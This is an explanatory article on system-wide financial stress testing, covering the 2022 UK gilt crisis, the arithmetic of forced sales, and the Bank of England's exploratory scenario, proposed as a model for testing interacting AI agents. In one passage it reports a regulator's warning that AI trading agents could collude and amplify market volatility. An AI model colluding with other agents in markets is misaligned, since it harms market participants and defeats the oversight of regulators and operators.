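# System-wide financial stress tests as a model for testing interacting AI agents

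## What a stress test is, and what an agent ecosystem is

In a supervisory stress test, a financial regulator imagines a crisis and works out, with or without the firms it oversees, how those firms would fare. Regulators have relied on these tests since the 2008 financial crisis, mostly to find out whether each bank could survive a bad recession. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, ran a system-wide exercise, a test that covers many kinds of firm at once and studies how their reactions combine. The Bank asked about 50 banks, funds, insurers and clearing houses how they would react to the same shock, and then how they would react to one another.

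Companies have begun to deploy AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and the agents of different companies can meet in the same markets, much as banks and funds do. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, mentioned the Bank's multi-round exercise and then said that "AI increases the importance of such work". Central banks have run system-wide exercises with real firms, but they are still experimenting with simulated AI traders. An exercise that brings together the real agents of different companies is so far only a proposal.

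### The sum behind a stress test

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, made up of loans, bonds and cash. It owes 92 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 8 is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. The regulator writes a scenario that describes an event, such as a deep recession, and the paths that house prices, interest rates and unemployment follow during it. In this scenario some borrowers default, some bonds lose value, and the bank loses 5. That leaves it with assets of 95, debts of 92 and equity of 3.

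The regulator compares that 3 with a required minimum. If the minimum is 2, the bank passes. If it is 4, the bank falls short by 1, and the regulator can press it to raise new equity or stop paying dividends. Real tests measure equity against risk-weighted assets and add up several years of income and losses, but they use the same subtraction. The calculation does not depend on what any other bank does.

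The US authorities made stress testing famous in 2009, during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies against a recession worse than forecasters expected, published each bank's results, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Bank of England tested eight large UK lenders against a common scenario in 2014 and has tested the big banks regularly since. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* now also lists tests covering insurers, cyber attacks and central counterparties, or clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade and guarantee each against the other's default.

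Meanwhile, lending and trading outside the banks grew. Pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and asset managers, which regulators call non-banks, now hold roughly half of the world's financial assets. They still rely on banks in a crisis, particularly for repo and market making. A repo is a short-term cash loan for which the borrower hands over bonds as security. In market making, a dealer, usually a large bank, quotes prices at which it will buy or sell, so a fund can sell bonds without waiting for another investor who wants them. Borrowing also exposes non-banks to margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover actual or potential losses on a position. A fund that cannot meet a margin call has to sell assets quickly.

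### The UK government bond crisis of September 2022

In 2022 all of this happened together in the market for gilts, which are UK government bonds. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds were at the centre of it. These funds help pension schemes keep the value of their investments in line with the value of the pensions they have promised. Those pensions will be paid over decades, and their value today rises when long-term interest rates fall. The value of long-dated gilts rises too, so a scheme that holds enough of them is hedged. Many schemes also wanted shares and other assets with higher returns, and LDI funds let them have both by buying gilts partly with borrowed money. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Sir Jon Cunliffe (2022), who then held Breeden's current post, put the sum invested in such strategies at over £1 trillion.

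The letter gives an example of a fund that has borrowed to pay for half of its gilts when gilt prices fall by around 30%. In the table below, the fund starts with gilts worth 100, and an added column shows the sale that would return it to its original leverage (the ratio of its gilts to its own capital).

| | At the start | After prices fall 30% | After selling gilts worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts | 100 | 70 | 40 |
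| Repo borrowing | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Capital (the cushion) | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Leverage | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |

So the fund has to either sell more than 40% of its remaining gilts at the new low price or get 15 of new money from the pension schemes behind it to pay down the loan. Getting money from the schemes was slow, especially for pooled funds, in which many small and medium-sized schemes invest together.

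A bond's yield, the return it offers a buyer at today's price, rises when its price falls. On Thursday 22 September long-dated gilt yields rose by around 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On Friday the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced unfunded tax cuts, which Dunton (2022) put at £45 billion in *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’*. Yields rose another 30 basis points, and LDI managers voiced their first concerns to the Bank. On Monday the 30-year yield rose by about 50 more. By that evening the managers were describing forced sales that, taken at face value, came to at least £50 billion, in a market that had recently traded £12 billion a day.

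Tuesday morning brought some relief, but by the evening the 30-year yield was 67 basis points above its morning level. Several managers told the Bank that multiple funds were likely to owe more than they owned. Those funds would probably have to start winding up the next day, and the banks that had lent to them would seize the gilts held as security and sell those too. In this loop, rising yields lower gilt prices, which triggers margin calls. The funds sell gilts to meet the calls, and the sales push yields up again.

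The Bank stopped it on Wednesday 28 September by announcing that it would buy long-dated gilts on whatever scale was needed. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank could buy up to £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in total in the first six auctions. Cunliffe attributed this partly to the credibility of the Bank's promise. By 18 October, as Pensions Expert reported, the Bank judged that LDI funds had built enough capital to withstand further jumps in yields, and the government had reversed nearly all of the tax cuts.

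Accounts differ on how close the pension system came to disaster. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* quoted Cunliffe's fear that the gilt market "would basically break down", but also reported that several industry experts rejected talk of widespread pension fund collapse, and that the Pensions Regulator thought most schemes had sensible plans for meeting collateral calls. Both views can be right. In Cunliffe's own example, the pension scheme's long-run finances may improve, because the value of its promises falls by more than the value of its other assets. The weak point was its LDI fund, which needed cash within days and had to raise it in a market where similar funds were all selling.

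Ordinary stress tests could have caught some of this if they had used a harsher scenario and covered more firms. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the whole system, had assessed whether the pension schemes with the largest derivatives positions could meet margin calls after a sudden rise in interest rates of up to 100 basis points. In the crisis, the 30-year yield rose by 160 basis points in a few days, when the largest daily rise on record had been 29 basis points. The Bank had not run stress tests on the LDI funds themselves, as Cunliffe confirmed to MPs, and it did not regulate them. It supervised the banks that lent to them, while the Pensions Regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were responsible for the schemes and the managers, and the funds were typically based abroad.

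Stress tests of individual firms would not have captured the loop between gilt sales and falling prices. Suppose a regulator had given one LDI fund a severe path for gilt prices and asked how it would cope. The manager could have truthfully answered that the fund would sell gilts. That would be a good answer for one fund in a market that trades £12 billion a day, but useless if the funds together needed to sell £50 billion. A test of one firm takes prices from the scenario, so it misses the effect that firms' own actions had on prices in September 2022. Breeden later described the mechanism in *The building blocks of resilience* as poorly managed leverage that amplified a sudden change in prices into a self-reinforcing spiral.

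Within weeks she argued that regulators must be able to see leverage building up across the whole financial system, according to Bloomberg's *BOE Calls for Tougher Global Regulation After UK Pensions Drama*. In June 2023 the Bank launched the wider exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). It published the final report in November 2024 and launched a second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*.

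### Agents, operators and developers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. A system that finds a hotel, books it and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends one is not much of an agent. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa expects the automatic settling of invoices between businesses to be among the first uses of agents in payments to gain real commercial traction.

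Usually one company, the developer, builds the model underlying an agent, and another, the operator, deploys the agent and sets its instructions, tools and limits. If a bank uses a model from Anthropic or OpenAI to pay its customers' bills, the bank is the operator and the AI company is the developer. The distinction matters for deciding what each company is responsible for, which UK regulators are still working out. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could themselves come under financial regulation once their products can arrange borrowing, payments or investments for consumers.

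An agent ecosystem is a group of AI agents, run by several operators, that affect one another through shared markets, services, data or messages. Visa's payment network is an early example in purchasing. In October 2026 it had nearly 50 live AI partners, and Visa expected to double that within months. Agents can affect one another without communicating. If two funds each let an agent trade gilts and both agents sell, each lowers the price the other gets.

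In a single-operator test, one developer or operator tests its own agents, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed or invented. For instance, a fund might feed last year's gilt prices to a trading agent and check what the agent would have bought and sold. This can expose many faults, but last year's prices don't change however much the agent sells, so the fund doesn't learn how the market would react.

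### How many agents are at work

The best figures for finance come from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The 80% figure doesn't show how autonomous the agents were. All the firms that had deployed agents used them to support human decisions. Agents could carry out actions within predefined rules at 46% of firms, and needed human approval only for certain actions at 22%. At 2% of firms, or about two, agents could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

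Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, the activities that matter most here. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The 105 firms surveyed described their own practices and cannot represent all of UK finance. Worldwide, 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI in the spring, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), though an experiment may be very modest.

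Shopping is at a similar stage. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive called the agent business "very small". Research that Mastercard cited in July, and that Hobart-Williams also reported, put agents at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase would be worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

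An ecosystem of autonomous trading agents barely exists, so there is little to stress-test yet. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that agents could strain the system by speeding up movements of deposits and investments, even when each agent works as intended. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, went further that month and raised the prospect of trading agents that collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The FCA's *The Mills Review* likewise forecasts a shift in risk from harm within a single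 firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending to acting.

Firms also already share suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. According to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Two operators can each test an agent carefully without knowing that both agents run on the same model or would sell on the same signal.

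The LDI managers were in a similar position in 2022. Each knew its own fund's leverage and its own plan to sell, but not that the planned sales totaled £50 billion. The Bank of England got that figure by hearing from all of them on a Monday evening, when the crisis was already under way. The question is whether operators of AI agents could learn the combined effect of their agents' actions in advance, and what a shared exercise could show them that separate tests cannot. In such an exercise, several operators' agents or response plans would face the same scenario and one another's reactions.

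## Why firms that pass alone can fail together

In Cunliffe's example, an LDI fund had to sell gilts worth 30 after gilt prices fell by 30%. The same calculation applies to any firm that invests borrowed money and tries to keep its leverage steady. Extending it to several firms that hold the same asset gives a formula for how much their sales worsen the original shock.

### The arithmetic of forced sales

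Suppose a firm has assets of 100, bought with 80 of debt and 20 of its own equity. Its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is 5. If the price of its assets falls by 4%, its assets fall to 96 and its equity to 16, so its leverage rises to 6. To bring leverage back to 5, the firm has to sell 16 of its assets and repay debt with the money, which leaves it with assets of 80.

More generally, let A be the firm's assets, L its target leverage and x the fall in price. The firm loses xA. Its assets are now worth A − xA, and its equity has gone from A/L to A/L − xA. Equity of that size supports L times as much in assets, which is A − LxA. The firm sells the difference:

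sale = (A − xA) − (A − LxA) = (L − 1)xA

The LDI fund had leverage of 2, so it had to sell as much as it had lost. A firm with no debt has leverage of 1 and sells nothing. At leverage of 10, a firm sells nine times its loss.

Those sales then lower the price. Suppose each unit sold lowers it by k = 0.0002, or 0.02%. The sale of 16 takes another 0.32% off the price. The firm loses money on that drop too, so it sells again, and the price drops again. Each drop is 8% as large as the one before it. If N such firms hold the asset, they all sell after every drop, and each drop is g times the previous one, where

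g = N × k × (L − 1) × A

This g measures the strength of the feedback. A first fall of x leads to a second of gx, a third of g²x, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the falls add up to

total fall = x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

With five firms, g is 0.4. The price falls by 4%, then by 1.6%, 0.64%, 0.26% and so on, and ends up 6.67% lower. The table shows the result for other numbers of firms. Each firm has assets of 100, so its loss in units equals the percentage fall.

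| Firms that react | Feedback strength g | Total fall in price | Can a firm that can bear a loss of 5 survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.08 | 4.35% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 6.67% | No |
| 10 | 0.80 | 20% | No, its equity is gone |
| 13 | 1.04 | No limit | No |

Suppose the regulator wants each firm to keep equity of at least 15, so a firm can bear a loss of 5. In an ordinary stress test, which takes the 4% fall from the scenario, every firm loses 4 and passes. A firm that also counted the effect of its own sales would find a loss of 4.35 and still pass. But if five such firms go through the same shock together, each loses 6.67 and fails, even though nothing about the firms themselves has changed. The extra 2.67 is amplification, the part of the total loss that comes from the firms' reactions rather than the first shock. Its share of the total always equals g, which here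 is 40%.

The formula simplifies in three ways. First, it holds A constant, although a firm that has sold assets has less to lose in the next drop. If holdings shrink with each sale, the loss in the five-firm case is about 5.8, which is still more than 5. Second, each unit sold moves the price by the same amount, whereas in a real market the first sales may barely move it and there may be no buyers for later ones. Third, every firm sells at once and in full, although some could raise new equity or temporarily accept higher leverage.

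These shortcuts matter more as g gets close to 1. Going from five firms to ten doubles g but raises the amplification from 2.67% to 16%. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the total fall would be 40% instead of 20%, so a small error in k, which nobody knows precisely, produces a large error in the answer. Once g reaches 1, each drop is at least as big as the last and the sum has no limit. Real prices stop falling for reasons outside the formula: the firms run out of things to sell, bargain hunters start buying, or a central bank steps in, as the Bank of England did in September 2022.

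### Forced sales among European banks

In *Vulnerable Banks* (2014), Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar applied the same sales rule to the 90 largest banks in the European Union. They took each bank's holdings from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test and sorted them into 42 classes, such as mortgages, corporate loans and the government bonds of each country. They assumed that selling €10 billion of any class would lower its price by 0.1%, and that a bank in need of cash would sell part of everything it owned. A loss on Greek bonds therefore leads to sales of mortgages, which lower mortgage prices and hurt banks that own mortgages but no Greek bonds.

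With many different banks and assets, g becomes a matrix that records how much a loss at each bank costs every other bank in the next round. Losses eventually multiply from one round to the next by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, just as they multiply by g in the simple case.

The researchers then modelled a 50% write-off of all Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt. The direct loss was €381 billion, or 40.1% of the banks' combined equity. A single round of forced sales cost a further 245% of that equity. If banks really behaved this way, the sales would do about six times as much damage as the write-off, though the 245% figure isn't a forecast, because banks can't lose more than all their equity.

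A regulator who knew only which banks had the most bad bonds would have had little idea which ones forced sales would hit hardest. Oesterreichische Volksbank would have lost about 20% of its equity directly, which ranked it 56th out of 90 banks. It ranked fifth for losses from forced sales, which would have cost it almost five times its equity. Across all the banks, the rank correlation between direct losses and losses from forced sales was 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero.

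There is some evidence that investors had noticed this risk. Among 49 listed banks, share prices fell about 5 percentage points more between the end of 2009 and July 2011 for each additional standard deviation of exposure to other banks' sales. The sample is small and comes from one crisis, but the comparison controlled for each bank's direct losses, size and leverage.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that size by itself does not affect total sales. If a regulator splits one bank into ten with the same assets and leverage, the ten together sell exactly as much as the one would have. The same is true in the simple formula, because g depends on N times A. But one firm with assets of 500 could discover the whole effect in its own test, if it included the effect of its sales on the price, while five firms with assets of 100 each could not, because none of them knows what the other four would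 do.

### Unpaid debts

One firm can also cause another to fail without either selling anything. Suppose firm A owes firm B 10 but has only 4. Firm B owes firm C 10 and has 3 of its own. If B assumes that A will pay in full, it expects to have 13 and passes its test. But A can pay only 4, so B has 7 and defaults.

Real debts are often harder to follow than that chain because they run in circles. What A can pay depends on what B can pay, which depends on C, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. In that set, each firm pays everything it owes or, if it can't, everything it has, including what the others have paid it.

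They also gave a quick way to find it. They start by assuming that every firm pays in full, and see which firms still can't pay their debts. They then work out what those firms can pay, pass on the shortfall, and check whether any more firms default. They repeat this until a round brings no new defaults, which takes at most as many rounds as there are firms. In a worked example from a 1999 draft of the paper, firms 1 and 4 default straight away, firm 2 defaults only because they have, and the process stops there. The draft is attached to Bleicher (2010), *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*, an official's memo published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

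The method separates firms that would fail anyway from firms that fail only because others do. Ordinary stress tests are designed to find firms 1 and 4, and they miss firm 2. But this model has no market prices, and it assumes that failure itself destroys no value. A shortfall shrinks as it passes from firm to firm, because each firm's own money absorbs part of it. In the example above, A fell short by 6, B used up its own 3 covering part of that, and C lost the remaining 3. Forced sales can do more damage because they lower the asset's price, which causes a loss for everyone who holds it, including firms that have never dealt with the seller.

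### Simulating the wider system

The Bank of England built its own models several years before it asked firms to take part in an exercise. Its staff began with a model of corporate bond markets and investment funds. *Simulating stress across the financial system*, by Baranova, Coen and colleagues, describes that model as a first step and does not try to predict outcomes.

Two years later, *System-wide stress simulation* (Aikman, Chichkanov and colleagues, 2019) modelled most of the UK financial system as seven representative firms: a pension fund, an insurer, an investment fund, a hedge fund, a dealer, a commercial bank and a money market fund. These firms trade government bonds, corporate bonds and shares, lend to one another through repo, and use interest rate swaps. After a shock, each firm works out what it would buy, sell or borrow within its limits. The model then adjusts prices until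 buyers and sellers match in every market. It doesn't need to assume a fixed k, because the fall in price depends on who is willing to buy.

Aikman and colleagues simulated a crisis by adding three stresses one at a time. They first worsened the outlook for companies. The hedge fund and the investment fund sold assets, but the insurer and the pension fund bought some of them. Next, the researchers made the dealer hit its leverage limit, so it sold assets and lent less to the hedge fund. Finally, they made the commercial bank hit its capital limit. Lending fell further, investors took money out of funds, and firms had to sell assets. By then, the value of UK traded assets had fallen by £221 billion.

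The same model has tipping points. Easing the commercial bank's capital limit by £5 billion or £10 billion did not reduce the £221 billion loss. Easing it by £15 billion reduced the loss by £126 billion, and easing it further made no additional difference. The simple formula has no tipping points below g = 1, where the total fall always grows in proportion to the first one. When firms have limits, a slightly larger shock can push one of them over its limit and start sales that would not otherwise have happened.

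*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) models banks separately instead of using one representative bank. It describes a financial system with five components: institutions, the contracts between them, the markets they trade in, the constraints they face, and their behaviour. The main experiments use 42 European banks and the results of the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test. In each step of the simulation, the banks update their balance sheets, and those close to a limit act. They might sell assets, stop lending to one another or call in repo loans. The simulation carries out all the actions at the end of the step, so no bank gains by going first.

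The researchers scaled the official shock up and down. With the shock at half its original size, the ordinary test showed no serious wave of failures. Once the banks could react, an average of about 10% of them failed if the authorities could close a failing bank without knock-on damage, and about 90% failed if every failing bank sold its assets in a hurry. The banks' results in the ordinary test were identical in both cases, so a regulator could not have used them to tell which outcome to expect.

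Making the ordinary scenario harsher may not make up for leaving out banks' reactions. The full official shock brought down only about 10% of banks when none reacted, while a quarter of that shock brought down about 50% when banks reacted and failing banks sold everything.

Different kinds of contagion also made one another worse. In one set of runs, losses on loans to failed banks alone brought down about 20% of banks. Asset sales, withdrawn funding and margin calls each brought down none on their own. All four together brought down about 80%. A regulator who tested them one at a time and added up the results would have expected only about 20% of banks to fail. Farmer and colleagues caution that their exact numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and they present their findings as qualitative. For instance, they didn't allow anyone to buy when prices fell, which probably makes the system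 look more fragile than it is.

### Why the Bank of England asked the firms

All of these models need a rule for what each firm does when it gets into trouble, and the choice of rule can matter more than the shock. Greenwood and colleagues reran their test with the same banks, holdings and write-off, but assumed that banks could sell only government bonds, not their loans. The damage from forced sales dropped from 245% of equity to 23%.

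Farmer and colleagues faced a similar problem with capital buffers, the extra equity that regulators want banks to hold in good times and use up in bad ones. Fewer banks fail if they let their buffers absorb losses than if they sell assets to keep the buffers intact, because selling spreads the losses. Regulators have said that banks may use the buffers, but a bank might still worry about how investors would react, and its balance sheet doesn't show what it would decide. Farmer and colleagues call behaviour "the biggest unknown we face", since a regulator could in principle collect data on almost everything else.

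Averaging over firms can also hide forced sales. Suppose two funds each face a margin call of 5, and one has 2 in cash while the other has 10. The average fund has 6, so a model with one representative fund shows no forced sales. But the first fund is 3 short and has to sell. Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 countries, makes the general point that averaging over firms in a model weakens the feedback regulators are looking for. The report also criticises the usual way of estimating price falls, which assumes a fixed effect of sales on prices. This method doesn't specify who buys the assets, and it relies on data from sales much smaller than those in a crisis.

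In its final report on the SWES, the Bank of England (2024) gave this weakness as a reason for involving firms. It noted that earlier system-wide work by central banks had mostly used models, which were well suited to studying how firms interact but did not capture complex behaviour under stress well. This had limited the work's influence on policy. So instead of assuming that firms would follow a rule, the Bank asked each one what it would do. A simple rule would have missed some of the answers. For example, some banks chose not to lend more in the repo market even though they had the capacity.

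Asking firms takes them and regulators many months, and the Banque de France and the Bank of England warn that firms may check their answers less carefully when nothing binding depends on them. Regulators can rerun a model the same afternoon with a different shock, so model-only tests remain in use, and several central banks are still developing them. The European Central Bank has one that traces losses between banks, investment funds and insurers, and the Bank of Canada is building another.

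The Bank of England has also gone back to models, this time using what firms told it. Risk.net's *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* reported that the Bank was setting up a permanent team of roughly six to ten people for this work. Its newer models estimate how much individual firms in six sectors would buy or sell. Asset managers, for example, had explained that investors withdraw money because they need cash, are rebalancing their portfolios, or are in a fund that has done badly, and the models now include all three reasons. Combining firms' answers with models seems sensible, although a rule based on what firms said in 2024 can still go out of date.

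### When the argument applies to other agents

The formula applies beyond banks and bonds to any group of agents that share some quantity, react when it changes, and by reacting push it further in the same direction. The feedback strength is the number of agents, times how strongly each one reacts, times how much each unit of reaction moves the quantity.

AI shopping agents from several companies could all use one payment service. If the service slows down and 100 payments fail, the agents try again. That is reasonable for a single agent, but together the retries add enough traffic to cause 40 more failures, and retrying those causes another 16. Here g is 0.4, as with the five firms, and if the pattern continues, about 167 payments fail in total.

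A thousand small agents that follow the same rule have the same effect on a service as one agent a thousand times the size, just as ten small banks sell as much as one bank ten times the size. But each operator that tests only its own agent would find almost no effect on the service.

The argument fails if any of the conditions is missing. If the agents use separate services, one agent's attempts can't slow down another's. Greenwood and colleagues found that separation also limits damage among banks. When they simulated merging the 20 banks most exposed to the bad bonds with six banks that held none, the damage from forced sales rose by 20% of the banks' total equity, because the healthy banks' assets were then sold too. The argument also fails if the agents don't react, or if the shared quantity barely responds to them.

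Most importantly, reactions can offset one another. Suppose the five firms in the worked example together sell 80 after the first fall of 4%, and other investors buy 80 because they think the lower price is a bargain. Then g is zero and the price stays 4% down. If those investors buy more than 80, g is negative and the final fall is smaller than the first. Similarly, shopping agents that wait longer after each failed payment would help a slow service by reducing its traffic.

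But investors who buy in a small shock may not buy in a large one. Farmer and colleagues cite evidence that investment funds often buy when prices fall but can switch to selling under stress. Buyers may also act too slowly. In the SWES, purchases of gilts roughly balanced sales, but sellers of sterling corporate bonds moved faster than the investors who might have bought from them.

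## How the Bank of England ran its system-wide exercise

The SWES ran from June 2023 to November 2024 and used an imaginary crisis lasting ten working days. At the launch, the Bank of England (2023) said it aimed to learn how banks and non-banks behave in a crisis, why they behave that way, and how their behaviour can amplify a shock. The Bank already ran separate stress tests for different parts of the financial system. In the speech *Interconnectedness, Innovation and Unintended Consequences*, Financial Policy Committee member Kroszner (2023) called that approach necessary but incomplete.

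The shock in the scenario hit markets worldwide, and firms had to work out its effect on their whole business, but the Bank studied only four markets in detail: gilts, gilt repo, sterling corporate bonds, and the derivatives that go with them. In the speech *Financial stability risks from the non-bank sector*, Foulger (2023), a Bank official, explained that the Bank could not cover everything and had picked the markets it thought mattered most to UK financial stability. Those markets are a small part of some participants' business. Gilt repo, for example, made up only about 6% of the repo business of the participating hedge funds, which told the Bank that losing access to repo on US government bonds would hurt them far more.

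### Choosing the firms

The Bank, the FCA and the Pensions Regulator picked firms that were active in the four markets and had different business models and investment strategies. The final list has 54 names, several from the same groups. It includes banks such as Barclays and Goldman Sachs, asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, insurers such as Rothesay, and the clearing houses LCH and ICE Clear Europe. HSBC and the trustee of an HSBC pension scheme both took part. The hedge funds followed three kinds of strategy: betting on price gaps between similar securities, betting on the direction of the economy, and following price trends. A fall in gilt prices can cause heavy losses under one of these strategies and large gains under another, so including only one kind would have skewed the results.

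The fifty participating firms are a tiny fraction of the thousands that trade in these markets, but they do much of the business. According to the Bank of England, they accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023, about 74% of banks' gilt repo activity, and over 90% of the market for LDI funds that use borrowed money. They also covered about half of the sterling money market funds, which hold very short-term assets and let investors withdraw cash quickly. An investor's share of trading can understate its importance, though, because one that hardly trades in a normal year may still own a lot of bonds and sell them in a crisis.

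Choosing large firms kept the work manageable, but large firms may cope better than small ones. Some participants pointed out that hedge funds outside the sample might be more vulnerable, and most banks said that if they had to cut lending they would prioritise their larger and preferred clients. Kroszner had warned that firms that look small individually can be large in aggregate, or can all react to a shock in the same way. To fill some of the gaps, the Bank also interviewed around 20 firms that did not take part, including trading firms, credit rating agencies and advisers to pension schemes.

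### What firms held and what they would sell first

The Bank spent the first few months asking firms what they held in the four markets, how much they would gain or lose if interest rates and other market variables moved, and in what order they would raise cash in a crisis. The industry calls this order a waterfall.

Suppose a pension fund loses £1 million for every basis point that gilt yields rise, and has to cover the loss with margin payments. If yields rise by 115 basis points, it needs £115 million. Its waterfall might start with £60 million of spare gilts that it can hand over as security, followed by £30 million in a money market fund. For the last £25 million, it has to sell corporate bonds. From these numbers, the Bank can estimate that the pension fund would sell corporate bonds only if yields rose by more than 90 basis points. It can also see that the money market fund now has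 to find £30 million. If many pension funds put corporate bonds third in their waterfalls, they will all start selling them at about the same time.

The Bank built a model from this information and used it to estimate how different shocks would affect the non-banks. It also drew on firms' own stress tests, past crises, staff judgement and a lot of advice from the participants. It wanted a shock big enough to force large amounts of cash and securities to change hands. That was sensible, since a mild shock would have revealed little about how firms behave under pressure. But the exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such pressure is, because the Bank chose a scenario that would produce it.

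### The ten-day crisis

In November 2023 the Bank sent participants a day-by-day story and the paths of about 40 market variables. The table summarises the story from the Bank's *Detail on the system-wide exploratory scenario hypothetical scenario* (2023).

| Working day | Share of the full shock reached | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A geopolitical crisis breaks out, and sovereign wealth funds sell large amounts of government bonds |
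| 2 | 55% | Rating agencies warn that they may downgrade several countries, including the UK, and some mid-sized hedge funds start to cut their positions |
| 3 | 75% | Rumours spread that some hedge funds have asked for more time to meet margin calls |
| 4 | 85% | One of these hedge funds defaults, and the banks that lent to it sell the securities it had pledged |
| 5 to 10 | 100% | Prices do not recover, the agencies downgrade the UK by one notch, and commentators warn of a recession on the scale of 2008 |

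Over the scenario's ten days, gilt yields rise by 115 basis points, about 90% of the move in ten-year gilts during the 2022 crisis. Credit spreads on sterling corporate bonds, the extra yield that investors demand for lending to companies rather than the government, widen by 130 basis points. That roughly matches the move in March 2020, when Covid set off a worldwide rush to turn investments into cash. The yield on a typical corporate bond reflects both increases, so it rises by about 245 basis points. The Bank chose a less extreme shock for shares, whose prices fall by less than in the worst ten days on record.

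The speed of the shock matters as much as its size. In the scenario, ten-year gilt yields jump by about 45 basis points on the first day, more than on any day since 2001. Some of the less disruptive ways to raise cash are then too slow. For example, a fund that has to give a month's notice to withdraw an investment can't use that money to meet a margin call the next day.

The Bank wanted government bond yields to rise while riskier assets fell in price. In a geopolitical crisis, investors usually buy government bonds for safety, which pushes yields down, so the Bank needed a large seller. It chose sovereign wealth funds, which normally hold on to their government bonds.

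Participants also had to assume that no government or central bank would take extraordinary measures like the Bank's intervention in September 2022, although banks could still borrow from the Bank's regular lending facilities. Without this assumption, a fund could have answered that it would wait for a rescue, and the Bank would have learned little about what happens before one.

Participants could see from the price paths on the first day where yields would be on the tenth, and a fund that knows prices will soon stop falling has much less reason to sell. The Bank tried to restore the uncertainty with a narrative in which the crisis has no end in sight and analysts expect the economy to get worse. It hoped that firms would then include the precautionary steps they would take out of fear in a real crisis, such as selling bonds before they need the cash. It is hard to judge how well this works,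 because risk managers with two months to fill in a template don't feel that fear.

The scenario also makes amplification harder to measure, because the price paths given to firms already include some of it, from forced sales by struggling hedge funds and by the banks that seize their securities. The exercise could measure only the amplification that participants added. None of those hedge funds took part, so the Bank did not count the same firm's sales twice.

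### Round 1: questions and answers

The questions depended on the type of firm. Non-banks had to work out how the shock would affect their business each day, then say what they would do about it and why. Clearing houses reported how much extra margin they would demand and how they would invest the cash they received.

Banks said how many bonds they would be willing to buy from their clients. For each participating client, a bank also said whether it would renew an expiring repo loan, whether it would agree to a bigger one, and what haircut it would apply before and after the shock. A haircut is the gap between the value of a bond and the amount a lender will advance against it, so if the haircut on a bond worth 100 rises from 2 to 4, the borrower gets 96 instead of 98.

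Each participant also estimated the margin it would pay to, or receive from, the others. For this question only, the Bank told firms to assume that the ten-day shock happened all at once and that their portfolios stayed the same. This was less realistic, but without these assumptions a bank and a clearing house could have given different figures for the same payment because they had assumed different trades during the ten days.

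The answers arrived in January 2024. The Bank reviewed each firm's answers, asked about anything unclear, corrected some discrepancies, and used its own model to check that the figures were plausible. Then it compared the firms' answers with one another. Suppose a fund plans to borrow £50 million more from its bank, and the bank has written that it would lend this client nothing extra. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but the fund's plan can't work. The Bank found several such expectation mismatches, the most important in repo.

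Asking firms also gave the Bank of England their reasons, which it could question in meetings. Kroszner argued that a list of what firms own can't capture how their positions change. But firms' answers only stated what they intended to do. The Bank acknowledged that in a real crisis, bank leaders might be more cautious about buying bonds than their banks' answers implied, especially if clients were trying to sell in several markets at once.

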